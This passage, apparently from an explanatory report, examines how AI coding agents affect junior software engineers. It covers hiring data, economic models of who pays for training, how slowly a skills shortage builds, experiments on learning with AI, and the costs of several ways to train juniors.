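| Every firm responds like the average firm that reaches a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Copilot affects only firms that adopted because of a review | 3.0 | 19% |
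| Copilot affects every adopter as strongly as those firms | 8.1 | 51% |

The last row is probably too high if early adopters used the time they saved to build more software, and too low if they cut hiring more sharply. On this evidence, coding assistants caused roughly a tenth to a half of the fall in technical hiring up to 2024, and other causes were responsible for the rest. The estimates don't cover agents, whose use grew mostly after the data end.

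### Studies that find little effect

Several researchers have looked for an effect of AI on total employment and found none. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists one such study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag and two from the Budget Lab at Yale, one of which adjusts for differences between exposed and unexposed occupations. Using American data up to 2024, Johnston and Makridis find that industries more exposed to AI gained jobs.

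These results don't contradict the fall among young workers, because the young are a small group. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employees in the payroll sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them, or about 4% of all employees, worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Even if AI caused the entire 21-point difference in growth, it would have lowered total employment by only about 0.9%, which is hard to detect in a survey. The most exposed occupations as a whole grew by 1.1% a year after ChatGPT's release, compared with 2.0% for the least exposed.

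Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish research is a more serious challenge. The 2026 version of their paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, finds the same pattern by age in Denmark as in the United States. But changes in employment at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI had caused the pattern, employment should have changed most at the firms that encouraged its use.

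This could still be consistent with an effect of AI. Staff often use AI without encouragement, so firms that don't promote it may be affected almost as much. Managers may also hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to improve, whatever their own firm does with it today. But Humlum and Vestergaard's result is a good reason not to assume that every fall in young people's employment since 2022 is due to AI. Denmark had the same fall, and something other than AI may have caused it there.

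Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, by contrast, find that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, while senior employment hardly changed. But adopters may differ from other firms in ways unrelated to AI, as Raymond and Dillon's two opposite results show. Using US government records, Tucker finds that AI-exposed industries hired fewer young people right after ChatGPT's release, though some of the decline may have begun earlier.

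One way to weigh this evidence is to give more credit to studies that identify which firms got the tool and give good reason to think the timing was accidental. Only Raymond and Dillon's study does both, and it finds a fall in junior hiring. Its estimate is imprecise, so a second study with the same design and more recent data would be more useful than another comparison of occupations.

### How many software jobs there are now

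The firms Raymond and Dillon studied employ 1.6 million technical workers in the United States, which they estimate is 38% of the country's programming workforce. That implies a workforce of about 4.2 million. There is no sign of a collapse in employment, but some parts of the industry have shrunk. Davis found that employment in computer systems design had fallen 5% since autumn 2022.

Job advertisements respond faster than employment. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, a daily index that equals 100 in February 2020, rose from 66.0 in early February 2025 to 72.1 on 1 May 2026. The figure of 27.5% below the pre-pandemic level implies that the index was at about 72.5 by October 2026, almost unchanged since May. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, also concludes that demand for engineers has stalled, using data on openings at more than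 9,000 technology companies and on career moves in the United States.

Inside INdiana Business (2026), in *US job openings rose to 7.7 million*, reports that openings across the economy had reached their highest level since May 2024, so weakness in the rest of the American labour market doesn't explain the stall.

Svenja Gudell, Indeed's chief economist, is more optimistic. According to Fortune (2026), she said demand for workers was growing most in the sectors most exposed to AI, and software job advertisements rose 14% in the year to April 2026. But a sector can grow fast after a steep fall without fully recovering. If the index is at 72.5 after a 15% rise, it started from about 63, so the rise reversed only about a quarter of the fall from 100.

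#### Who the advertisements are for

Indeed Hiring Lab, the company's research arm, calculates that senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software advertisements between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in their title, some of them also senior, accounted for 37% of the increase. More than 47% of software advertisements in April 2026 mentioned AI somewhere in the text.

The 71% doesn't necessarily mean that employers are moving towards senior staff, because Hiring Lab (2026) also reports that software advertisements are already overwhelmingly for senior roles. Suppose 71 of every 100 advertisements were senior in May 2025. If 10 of the next 14 were also senior, the senior share would still be 71%, and openings for everybody else would have grown about as fast as senior ones. Showing a shift would require the senior share in both years.

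Earlier data provide better evidence of a shift. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience Requirements Have Tightened Amid the Tech Hiring Freeze* (2025) found that in early 2025, advertisements for senior and managerial technology jobs were 19% below their pre-pandemic level, while those for standard and junior jobs were 34% below. The share of advertisements requiring at least five years of experience rose from 37% in the second quarter of 2022 to 42% three years later, while fewer required two to four years.

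Most of this happened before agents were common, so agents can't have started it. Employers can also ask for more experience when many experienced people are looking for work, even if the job hasn't changed.

Job advertisements are becoming a less reliable measure of demand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to write more advertisements for jobs they are less likely to fill. If so, a 14% rise in advertisements could mean a smaller rise in hiring.

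### Computing graduates without work

In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that 7.1% of recent computing graduates were unemployed. This fits a fall in junior hiring, but the rate can also rise without one if more people graduate. Suppose employers hire 93 new graduates a year. If the number of graduates grows from 96 to 100, their unemployment rate rises from 3.1% to 7%.

However, a larger number of graduates can't fully explain the data. More applicants should make young engineers easier to hire and push down their pay, so employers should end up with more of them. In the payroll data, the number of young developers fell, and for a time their average pay grew faster than that of older developers. Lower demand for juniors better explains the fall in employment, though a larger graduating class could also raise the jobless rate.

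An unemployment rate also misses some of the people who couldn't find engineering work. A computing graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, and one who gives up looking or starts another degree is left out of the rate. To measure whether juniors can still start an engineering career, one would need the share of graduates who have an engineering job a year after graduating.

### Layoffs and rehiring

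A company that lays off engineers and says AI can do their work provides only weak evidence that it can. The company may need to cut costs because sales are poor, and crediting AI may sound better to investors. Spending on AI can also lead to layoffs, even if the AI does none of the work. Tech Times UK has reported that Amazon was cutting corporate jobs while it planned to spend $220 billion on AI. A company in that position may be moving money from salaries to data centres.

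The hiring studies show little sign of widespread layoffs, but their evidence is not conclusive. Raymond and Dillon's data stop before most firms had agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no rise in departures of young workers up to June 2026, though they cite a Californian study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

Some companies later want people back. Tech Times UK also reported that Amazon was seeking former employees for AI jobs after mass layoffs. The new jobs may need different skills from the old ones, so this may not be a reversal, and one company can't show how common rehiring is. But we would expect reversals if managers cut staff because of what they thought AI would soon be able to do. Raymond and Dillon suggest that some of the early fall in hiring could likewise reverse if firms expected more from AI tools than the tools delivered.

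Whether a layoff has been reversed depends on which jobs return as well as how many. Suppose a company dismisses 100 engineers, half of them junior, and hires 60 a year later. If it hires for the same roles at the same levels, AI has replaced at most 40 people. If all 60 are experienced, the company has 10 more experienced engineers than before the layoffs, and 50 junior jobs are still gone.

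## Deciding whether it pays to train a new engineer

A company that trains a junior engineer spends money now and earns it back only if the engineer stays and becomes worth more than their pay. Hiring the junior makes sense if the expected later gain is larger than the cost of training:

cost of training = years × (pay + mentoring − value of the junior's work)

expected later gain = chance of staying × (value of later work − later pay)

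In this illustrative case, a junior engineer costs more than they produce for two years. Sixty percent of engineers stay after that, and each of them brings the company $200,000 more than their pay over the following years.

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a year | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Mentoring for a year | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Value of the junior's work for a year | $90,000 | $50,000 |
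| Cost of two years of training | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| Expected later gain | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Result for the company | +$40,000 | −$40,000 |

The junior's work loses value because agents can now do the same small features and repairs cheaply. The company therefore loses money on the training, even though the junior learns as much as before and will be just as useful later. To break even, the company would now need 80% of the engineers it trains to stay, up from 40%.

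The industry as a whole may still gain. If an engineer who leaves is worth the same $200,000 to the next employer, training that costs $160,000 produces $200,000 of value. Companies would be better off if they all trained juniors, but each one gains more by letting others do the training.

### Who pays for skills that other companies can use

*Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) separates general training, which is useful to many employers, from specific training, which is useful only to the employer that provides it. Learning to test and debug programs is mostly general training, while learning that a clinic's billing system reads the list of reminders at midnight is specific.

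If employers compete freely for staff, rivals will offer an engineer with general training everything that engineer is worth, so the company that did the training gains nothing. Becker concludes that trainees have to pay for general training themselves by accepting lower wages:

trainee's pay = value of the trainee's work − cost of teaching

In the example, the junior would earn $50,000, which is the $90,000 value of the work minus $40,000. If agents cut the value of the work to $50,000, pay would fall to $10,000, which few people could live on. If the work were worth only $30,000, the junior would have to pay the company $10,000 a year.

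Becker uses this reasoning to argue, against an older view, that competing firms have a reason to train people whom rivals can hire away, as long as the trainee bears the cost. *Beyond Becker Training in Imperfect Labor Markets* explains that, in Becker's theory, too little training can happen only when workers can't borrow or live on low pay, and that better loans may then be a better remedy than subsidies. Agents push low starting pay much lower, which makes this minor exception in the theory a serious problem.

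The cost of specific training is easier to share. The company loses its investment if the engineer quits, and the engineer loses theirs if they are laid off, so Becker expects both to pay part of the cost and collect part of the return. The company then offers somewhat more than the engineer could earn elsewhere, which makes quitting less likely. In the example, giving each engineer who stays an extra $20,000 would cut the company's gain from each from $200,000 to $180,000. With agents, the extra pay would pay off only if it raised the share who stay from 60% to at least 89%.

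Companies do sometimes pay for general training. *Why Do Firms Train?* attributes this to employers knowing more about their own staff than rivals do. A rival that can't tell how good an engineer is will offer less than the engineer is worth, so the current employer can also pay less and recover some of its training costs. German data supported this explanation and contradicted the idea that the skills were actually specific to one employer. The effect is weaker where people change jobs often.

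Evidence from software engineering suggests that training makes engineers easier to poach. Ide cites Emanuel and colleagues' study of a large American company that closed its offices and later called staff back. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback, later wrote better code and were more likely to leave for better jobs.

Firms used to be able to tolerate the risk that juniors would leave after training, because the juniors' routine work helped pay for it. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that can bill a first-year lawyer's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour, which covers the lawyer's salary during training. If AI does the reviews, the firm has to recover the whole cost of training later, from lawyers who are free to leave.

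### Why the number of junior jobs can mislead

Training can get worse even if every junior still has a job. In Ide's model, people spend one period of life as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert, so progress depends on how many novices learn from the best. Ide shows that

growth factor per period = (novices per expert)^*θ*

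where *θ* is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest.

In Ide's numerical example, *θ* is 0.5 and each working expert has 1.7 novices. The model has as many novices as experts, so only the best 59% of experts take on novices. Automation then cuts the number of novices per expert to 1.2. The displaced novices move to less skilled experts, so the best 83% now have novices. Everybody still has a job, but growth per period drops from about 30% to 10%.

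| Periods after the automation | Output compared with no new automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | About the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

The example's discount rate suggests that a period lasts about ten years, so output would stay higher for almost 30 years before falling behind. Ide chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as a forecast for software.

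In Ide's model, the best experts cut back too far on training juniors because wages can't fall below zero. Suppose working beside an outstanding engineer would raise a junior's later earnings by $300,000, but the engineer would make $50,000 more by using an agent than by taking on the junior unpaid. Both would gain if the junior paid the engineer $60,000. But the junior doesn't have the money, and a lender can't repossess tacit knowledge if the junior fails to repay, so the engineer uses the agent. Ide finds that automation can then leave society worse off overall if people give enough weight to future generations.

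Automation can instead speed up growth if agents save the best engineers so much time that each runs two projects with 1.2 juniors apiece, or 2.4 in total, rather than one project with 1.7. Ide thinks early evidence on AI fits displacement better, because junior employment has fallen in exposed jobs. But nobody has yet tracked which experts the affected juniors went on to work with. In the model, automating tasks that teach juniors nothing does no harm, so the harm depends largely on which routine tasks were useful practice.

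### When an apprenticeship stops paying

Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* looks more closely at the bargain between one expert and one junior. The junior can't pay for training in advance or make a binding promise to pay afterwards. The expert therefore stretches out the training and takes payment in cheap work, as Rayo explains in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

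AI affects this bargain in two ways. Juniors have to know more before they are worth anything, because AI does the simple work almost for free. That leaves the expert with less knowledge to sell and a shorter period of cheap work in return. But AI can also make fully trained people more productive, which gives juniors more to learn and makes advanced ones more valuable. *Training in the Age of AI* compares these effects with what it calls the expertise leverage ratio:

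expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If this ratio is above *e*, about 2.718, then in the model, apprenticeships are always at least as profitable as they were before AI. Below *e*, they may be less profitable, and further advances in AI could make them collapse.

Suppose a junior who can just outperform an agent produces $60,000 of work a year and a fully trained engineer produces $180,000, three times as much. If better agents raise both figures by $40,000, to $100,000 and $220,000, the trained engineer produces more than before but only 2.2 times as much as the junior. To stay above the threshold ratio of about 2.72, the trained engineer would have to produce about $272,000. Better agents can therefore make experienced engineers more valuable and still make it less worthwhile to train new ones.

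The exact threshold depends on the model's assumptions, so a ratio of 2.6 isn't by itself a reason for a company to stop hiring juniors. Watching whether the ratio rises or falls is more useful.

### Learning from only the hardest work

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) argues that a company can employ plenty of juniors and still produce few experienced engineers. It assumes that people build tacit knowledge by doing work without AI when the result matters. As AI takes over more tasks, juniors can learn only from those that remain, which tend to be the hardest.

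In Catrinescu's simulation of a company, the number of juniors is lowest in 2027. Their share of staff then rises from 58% to 66% by 2035, because juniors with AI can do work that used to need experienced people, at a third of the cost. But too few juniors become experienced, so from 2032 the company has fewer experienced people than it needs, and it loses 1.5% of its output by 2035 and 9% by 2050.

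These dates are rough because Catrinescu chose how quickly companies adopt AI instead of estimating it, and had no measurements of how quickly AI absorbs experts' knowledge. The central assumption is also uncertain. Catrinescu cites a study of four Polish clinics where doctors began using AI to help detect growths in the bowel. Afterwards, they found growths in 22.4% of examinations done without AI, down from 28.4% before. That suggests experienced people can lose skills they stop practising, but it doesn't show that juniors can't learn from checking and correcting an agent's work.

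If Catrinescu is right, good training costs more than the earlier example suggests. Suppose a company gives its junior only work that agents can't do. The junior is slower and produces $30,000 of value a year instead of $50,000. Mentoring costs $60,000 a year instead of $40,000. Two years of training then cost $240,000, twice the expected later gain.

In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers said they were less willing to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee when the tasks needed judgement and independent problem-solving than when they were standardised. The difference was 0.54 points on a five-point scale. But the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both junior and experienced staff over the next two years. They may think juniors are better than AI at complex tasks and still have fewer jobs to offer.

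### How slowly a shortage builds

Take an industry with 100 experienced engineers, of whom 4% leave each year. It takes six years for a junior to become experienced, and four juniors do so each year, which keeps the total steady. Companies then cut their junior intake by 40%, about the fall that Raymond and Dillon estimated for Copilot adopters. For six years nothing happens to the number of experienced engineers, because earlier intakes are still coming through. After that, only 2.4 juniors a year complete their training:

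experienced engineers after *t* years = 60 + 40 × 0.96^(*t* − 6), for *t* of six or more

| Years after the cut | Experienced engineers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 |
| 10 | 94 |
| 16 | 87 |
| 26 | 78 |
| In the long run | 60 |

Companies see the savings in the first year's accounts, but they can easily overlook a loss of six engineers over ten years, especially if agents make the remaining engineers more productive. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) compares this to borrowing, since companies keep up their output today by running down skills they will need later. The paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how much skill companies lose this way.

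The delay also makes the shortage hard to reverse. If companies notice it in year 10 and immediately resume hiring four juniors a year, the number of experienced engineers keeps falling until year 16. Ten years later, the number has recovered only to 91. To close the whole gap within year 17, 17 juniors would have to complete their training that year instead of the usual four, and companies would have had to hire them in year 11. Farrag describes a similar delay, expecting juniors whose learning suffered in 2025 to be ready for senior design work only between 2030 and 2035.

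The example assumes that the need for experienced engineers stays the same. Catalini and colleagues expect it to grow, because people will have more agent work to check while fewer learn how to check it. They call this the "missing junior loop". If the need grew by 1% a year, the industry would need about 110 experienced engineers in year ten but have 94. Growth would account for ten of the missing 16, and the cut in hiring for the other six.

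### Whether higher pay would bring engineers back in time

A shortage should raise experienced engineers' pay and attract more people to the profession, but they may arrive late. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, studied this problem in the American engineering market from 1948 to 1972. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) describes the cycle. When demand suddenly rises, as it did after the creation of NASA in 1958, no new engineers are ready, so salaries jump. More students choose engineering, and about four years later they graduate together. Salaries drop, enrolment falls, and another shortage follows. The table shows a made-up example.

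| Time | Engineers | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 100 | $117,000 |
| Start of the boom | 100 | $170,000 |
| 4 years later | 116 | $138,000 |
| 8 years later | 106 | $157,000 |
| 12 years later | 112 | $146,000 |
| In the long run | 110 | $150,000 |

*Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988) extended Freeman's model and found that it closely followed enrolment from 1948 to 1986. Engineers' starting salaries relative to other graduates' earnings were among the most important influences on enrolment.

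The swings may be smaller than the model implies, because students don't look only at current salaries. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that enrolment responded strongly to career prospects and that a model in which students partly anticipate future demand fitted the data reasonably well. According to a National Academies discussion of their work, such students make the supply of engineers less volatile. For example, a student who expects a shortage in 2036 might start a computing degree now because others are staying away.

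It takes closer to ten years than four, though, to produce an experienced software engineer, because a degree is followed by six years of practice. The current market also discourages students, since many recent computing graduates can't find work. If students respond mainly to these job prospects, enrolment will fall now and make a shortage in the 2030s worse.

Some ways to find engineers are faster. Hiring unemployed graduates saves four years because they already have the degree. The National Academy of Engineering notes that skilled immigration can adjust the number of engineers within about a year, which makes the swings faster and smaller. But immigration can supply experienced engineers only if other countries have kept training them.

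Higher pay for experienced engineers also doesn't directly create junior jobs. It makes training juniors more expensive, because experienced engineers do the mentoring. If their pay rises by 25%, the cost of mentoring in the example rises from $40,000 to $50,000 a year, which adds $20,000 over two years of training. Companies will hire more juniors only if the expected gain from a trained engineer rises by more than that. If rivals offer trained engineers the full value of their work, the engineers get the gain instead of the companies that trained them.

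Some people may avoid the profession even if lifetime pay stays the same. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that automating junior tasks can move pay from early in a career to later. Suppose an engineer earns $20,000 a year less for the first six years and $20,000 a year more for the next six. At a discount rate of 5%, the career is worth about $26,000 less at the start, so fewer people choose it. If automation saves only a little money, this can lower the economy's long-run output.

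This happens in Asriyan and colleagues' model even though workers can borrow freely and markets work perfectly. A shortage therefore doesn't prove that companies have made a mistake or that government could help everyone by preventing it. People who are already experienced get the higher pay without having had the lower pay as juniors, so they would lose if a policy stopped the change. Asriyan and colleagues found some support for their theory in American data on robots. In industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the average age of staff rose more, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened.

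### If agents remove the need first

These warnings all depend on companies still needing about as many experienced engineers in ten or twenty years as they do now. If agents lower the number needed by 1% a year, the shortage in the example never appears. In year 16, companies would need 85 experienced engineers and have 87. The 40% cut in junior hiring would then look sensible, and a faster fall in the number needed would leave companies with too many experienced engineers.

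The possibility of such a fall also makes training someone now less worthwhile. If there is a one-in-three chance that agents will make a junior hired today unnecessary before the company recovers its costs, the expected later gain falls from $120,000 to $80,000. That would barely have covered the cost of training before agents, and it covers only half the cost now.

A company could still justify the training if it expected a severe shortage of engineers in the cases where agents don't remove the need for them. The gain from an engineer who stays would have to double, from $200,000 to $400,000. A shortage could make trained engineers that valuable, but rivals would also offer them more, so the company would have to pay more to keep them and would be less likely to succeed. Companies therefore have the best reason to train juniors if their engineers rarely leave, or if their software takes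 so long to learn that an outsider couldn't quickly replace someone who knows it.

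## Training new engineers when agents do the routine work

Most experienced engineers learned on real tasks small enough that mistakes did little harm. A junior engineer fixed a minor bug, a colleague reviewed the fix and sent it back for changes, and the next task was a little harder. After a few years, the junior was designing changes and taking responsibility for them. Few companies planned this training, and agents now do most of the small tasks it relied on.

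### Which steps are disappearing

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed 14 people in South Korea in March 2026 to find out how this path is changing. Six were engineers with at least six years of experience, and eight were students or recent graduates who hadn't yet started work. Each interview took about 50 minutes, and Yu and Moon looked mainly for themes that came up in both groups.

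The experienced engineers said that AI let them do small tasks they would once have passed to a junior. One start-up founder had let many juniors go in late 2025 and noticed no effect. He couldn't think of anything a junior did better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won, or roughly $70. But an engineer at a large company said that juniors there did much the same work as before, with AI as an extra tool. Yu and Moon tentatively suggest that juniors keep their tasks where a company has a formal training programme and lose them where managers assign work purely for efficiency.

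Both groups most missed the chance to make mistakes. One student had seen only good examples and said, "I don't know what not to do." An experienced engineer independently defined seniority as knowing how work should not be done. Another student got the same grade in two courses but felt they had learned much more in the one where ChatGPT couldn't do the assignments. That student had tried working without AI but gave up because classmates who used it were getting nearly perfect scores.

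Yu and Moon interviewed only 14 people, whom they found through their own contacts, so their study can't show how common these experiences are. The students were describing coursework rather than jobs. To find out whether people learn less with AI, researchers have to compare learners who have it with similar learners who don't.

### Experiments on learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report the trial closest to learning on the job. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant that had access to their code and could write the full solution. All the developers then took a quiz without AI.

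The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about two grades, and weren't significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them this skill.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

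| How the developer used AI | Developers | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
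| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The developers who asked the AI only about concepts were almost as fast as those who delegated everything to it, and scored much higher. But the groups were tiny and the developers chose their own methods, so the more curious or capable ones may have been more likely to ask about concepts.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of AI help for 54 computing students building a small web game. Some students used an agent that edits code directly. Others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code.

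The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent users did worse. Novices with an agent also handed in code as accurate as more skilled students' code, but understood less of it. A manager who looks only at finished work could therefore miss that a junior isn't learning.

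*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) reports a third trial, which compared students using ChatGPT with students using ordinary web search on three short C programming tasks. The table shows the results for the 55 students included in the analysis.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
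| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code students called their own | 45% | 81% |

Both groups forgot little over the two days, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less in the first place. But part of the quiz covered details of the students' own solutions, which an engineer can forget without losing any general skill.

AI doesn't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. When tested without AI, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of them had used it to explain concepts. They also spent less of their time writing and more reading, which suits a test of facts, but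 a programmer who writes less code may lose the practice the task was meant to provide.

All these trials lasted a few hours at most, and most used models that are well out of date. Newer agents can finish more of a task alone, so juniors have less reason to think about the work. But juniors could also learn more from better models, and nobody has yet followed junior engineers for a year or more to see which effect is larger.

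### AI that gives answers and AI that teaches

The same model can do a learner's work or help the learner do it. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bastani and others in which school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including that one, that steered learners towards using AI as a tutor. Four of them raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

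Withholding answers isn't enough to make AI a good teacher. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 132 programming students one of four AI assistants. Two replied only with questions, and two gave short, direct explanations without complete solutions. One assistant of each type could see the problem and the student's code. Students rated the questioning assistant that could see their work as the least helpful with the tasks. Of the students who had it, 23% also used another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups, although that difference could be due to chance. The groups did not clearly differ in how well they understood the task afterwards.

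The learner also has to want to learn. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a tutor that a lecturer built for a class of about 15, which taught by asking questions. It worked very well for students who wanted to understand the material, but those who just wanted answers could get them from an ordinary chatbot in another browser tab. Junior engineers are in the same position as those students if their employer judges them by the number of tasks they finish.

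### Six ways to train a junior engineer

The table estimates the cost of different kinds of training for one junior. It uses the earlier figures of $120 an hour for an experienced engineer and $50,000 a year for the value of a junior's work, or about $29 an hour. The amounts of time are illustrative.

| Training | Time it takes | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Writing some code unaided | Four hours a week, at half the usual output | $2,600 |
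| Explaining and testing agents' code | 15 minutes a day with an experienced engineer | $6,600 |
| Working with a named mentor | Four hours of the mentor's time a week | $21,600 |
| Practising on simulated failures | One day a month, with ten juniors sharing each exercise | $5,100 |
| Rotating through operations | Three months at half the usual output | $6,300 |
| Starting as a supervisor of agents | Half an hour a day of second review by an experienced engineer | $13,200 |

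All the rows except the last add up to about $42,000 a year, close to the $40,000 for mentoring in the earlier example. A company that could afford to train juniors at all could therefore afford most of these methods.

#### Writing some code unaided

Juniors who write code themselves learn to find faults and to understand how a program works. The trials by Shen and Tamkin and by Balepur and colleagues both support this, though neither shows how many hours a week are enough. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) found that engineers gave lower ratings to many of the activities around writing code when they worked with AI. Juniors may therefore need to set aside time for practice that used to be part of a normal day. Some experienced engineers at Anthropic already do this, occasionally solving a problem by hand that they know Claude could solve.

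One difficulty with unaided work is that people cheat. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. A deadline makes cheating more likely, so unaided work should have its own time and shouldn't count towards a junior's output. It should also focus on what the junior needs to learn. In another pilot, developers without AI lost so much time to basic Python errors that only 60% finished both Trio tasks. Shen and Tamkin then added Python hints to the main study.

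#### Explaining and testing agents' code

Asking juniors to explain an agent's change teaches them to read code and to check it. At the clinic, a junior might have to explain why the new reminder can't be sent after midnight, then write a test that fails if it is. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two developers who had AI write their code and then asked questions about it got the best quiz scores. In Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users who approved changes file by file got 78% of the questions about their code right, while those who accepted changes automatically got 62%. The file-by-file reviewers also knew more to begin with, which explains some of the difference.

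Even the careful reviewers understood less than the average student who had used the chatbot and written the code. Reviewing is therefore a poor replacement for all unaided work. Reviewing also fails if the junior just repeats the agent's explanation, so the experienced engineer should ask about something the agent didn't mention.

#### Working with a named mentor

A mentor can pass on tacit knowledge, such as which customer will complain. Mentoring is the most expensive method, but the study of younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues suggests it works.

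Each junior should have a specific person as a mentor, because juniors no longer have to ask colleagues for help. One Anthropic employee said they now took 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude. But a senior engineer there, who missed the juniors' questions, thought they were getting better answers and learning faster. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equal gains on the GRE, a graduate school admission test.

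A mentor can leave textbook questions to AI and spend the time on what isn't written down. If a third of the mentor's hours used to go on them, this would save about $7,200 a year. Mentoring fails when it is an extra duty for somebody who already supervises too many agents, so the company has to give the mentor less other work.

#### Practising on simulated failures

If juniors no longer make enough mistakes of their own to learn from, a company can plant faults for them to find. An experienced engineer breaks a copy of the clinic's program, and the juniors have to find out why it has stopped sending reminders to patients. They learn to diagnose faults under pressure without harming anybody.

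Yu and Moon point to two industries that maintain skills that automation leaves unused. The US aviation regulator urges airlines to give pilots chances to fly manually, and nuclear regulations require licensed operators to train regularly in simulators. In software, the nearest evidence comes from *AI Cosmos* (2026), a randomised trial with 54 learners. Some practised in a scenario with a workbench, where they ran and repaired code with AI help. They improved more than learners for whom the same model acted as an ordinary chatbot or a teacher. But the trial taught algorithms rather than emergency repairs.

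Simulations fail if juniors learn to spot the kinds of faults their trainers tend to plant. They are also expensive for small companies. If each exercise takes two days to prepare, a company with one junior would pay about $26,000 a year instead of $5,100, unless it shared exercises with other companies.

#### Rotating through operations

Juniors learn what happens to code after release by spending a few months with the team that keeps the live system running. At the clinic, they would discover the link between reminders and bills. There is no good trial of this method, but one engineer in Yu and Moon's study described her team's version. A newcomer's first task can be as small as adding a missing full stop, then taking the change through review and release to customers. Later tasks are larger and come without instructions, and eventually the team asks newcomers to find and solve a problem.

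Agents do much of the work in operations too, so a junior engineer there may just watch. It helps to let the junior write down a diagnosis before seeing the agent's. Mistakes on a live system can be expensive, so an experienced engineer should approve every change until the junior has a good record.

#### Starting as a supervisor of agents

Some juniors could skip most of the old path and direct agents from their first day. They would learn to specify tasks, split them up and judge results. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that fluency with AI is a separate skill that seniority doesn't reliably predict, and recommended teaching it explicitly to new staff. One company in that study already judges candidates partly on the quality of their prompts. An engineer interviewed by Yu and Moon expected people who had built things with AI since childhood to arrive at a senior level.

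Having juniors judge AI's work is the least proven way to train them. It gives them the task that most depends on experience, and the trials suggest they may not notice what they don't understand. The start-up founder in Yu and Moon's study said his generation could judge AI's work only because it had 20 years of experience.

The risk is acceptable where faults are cheap. If a junior misses a serious fault in five more tasks per hundred than an experienced engineer does, the extra misses cost an average of $25 a task when each fault costs $500, and $500 a task when each costs $10,000. Juniors could start with internal tools and move to riskier software once they find planted faults about as often as experienced colleagues do.

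### Employers that still hire juniors

Some large employers say they are still hiring juniors, or even hiring more of them. *They come in with an energy and excitement* (Hale, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to take on 11,000 interns and junior staff in 2026. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said such people bring "a new view on things". IBM said in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. Cloudflare, an internet security and services company, aimed to hire 1,111 interns in 2026.

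These are statements of intent by companies that benefit from looking generous to young people. Amazon had also cut 16,000 jobs earlier in the year. An internship may last only a few months, and a tripled intake may still be small. To tell whether these programmes produce experienced engineers, one would need to know how many interns get permanent jobs and how many of them are still building software three years later.

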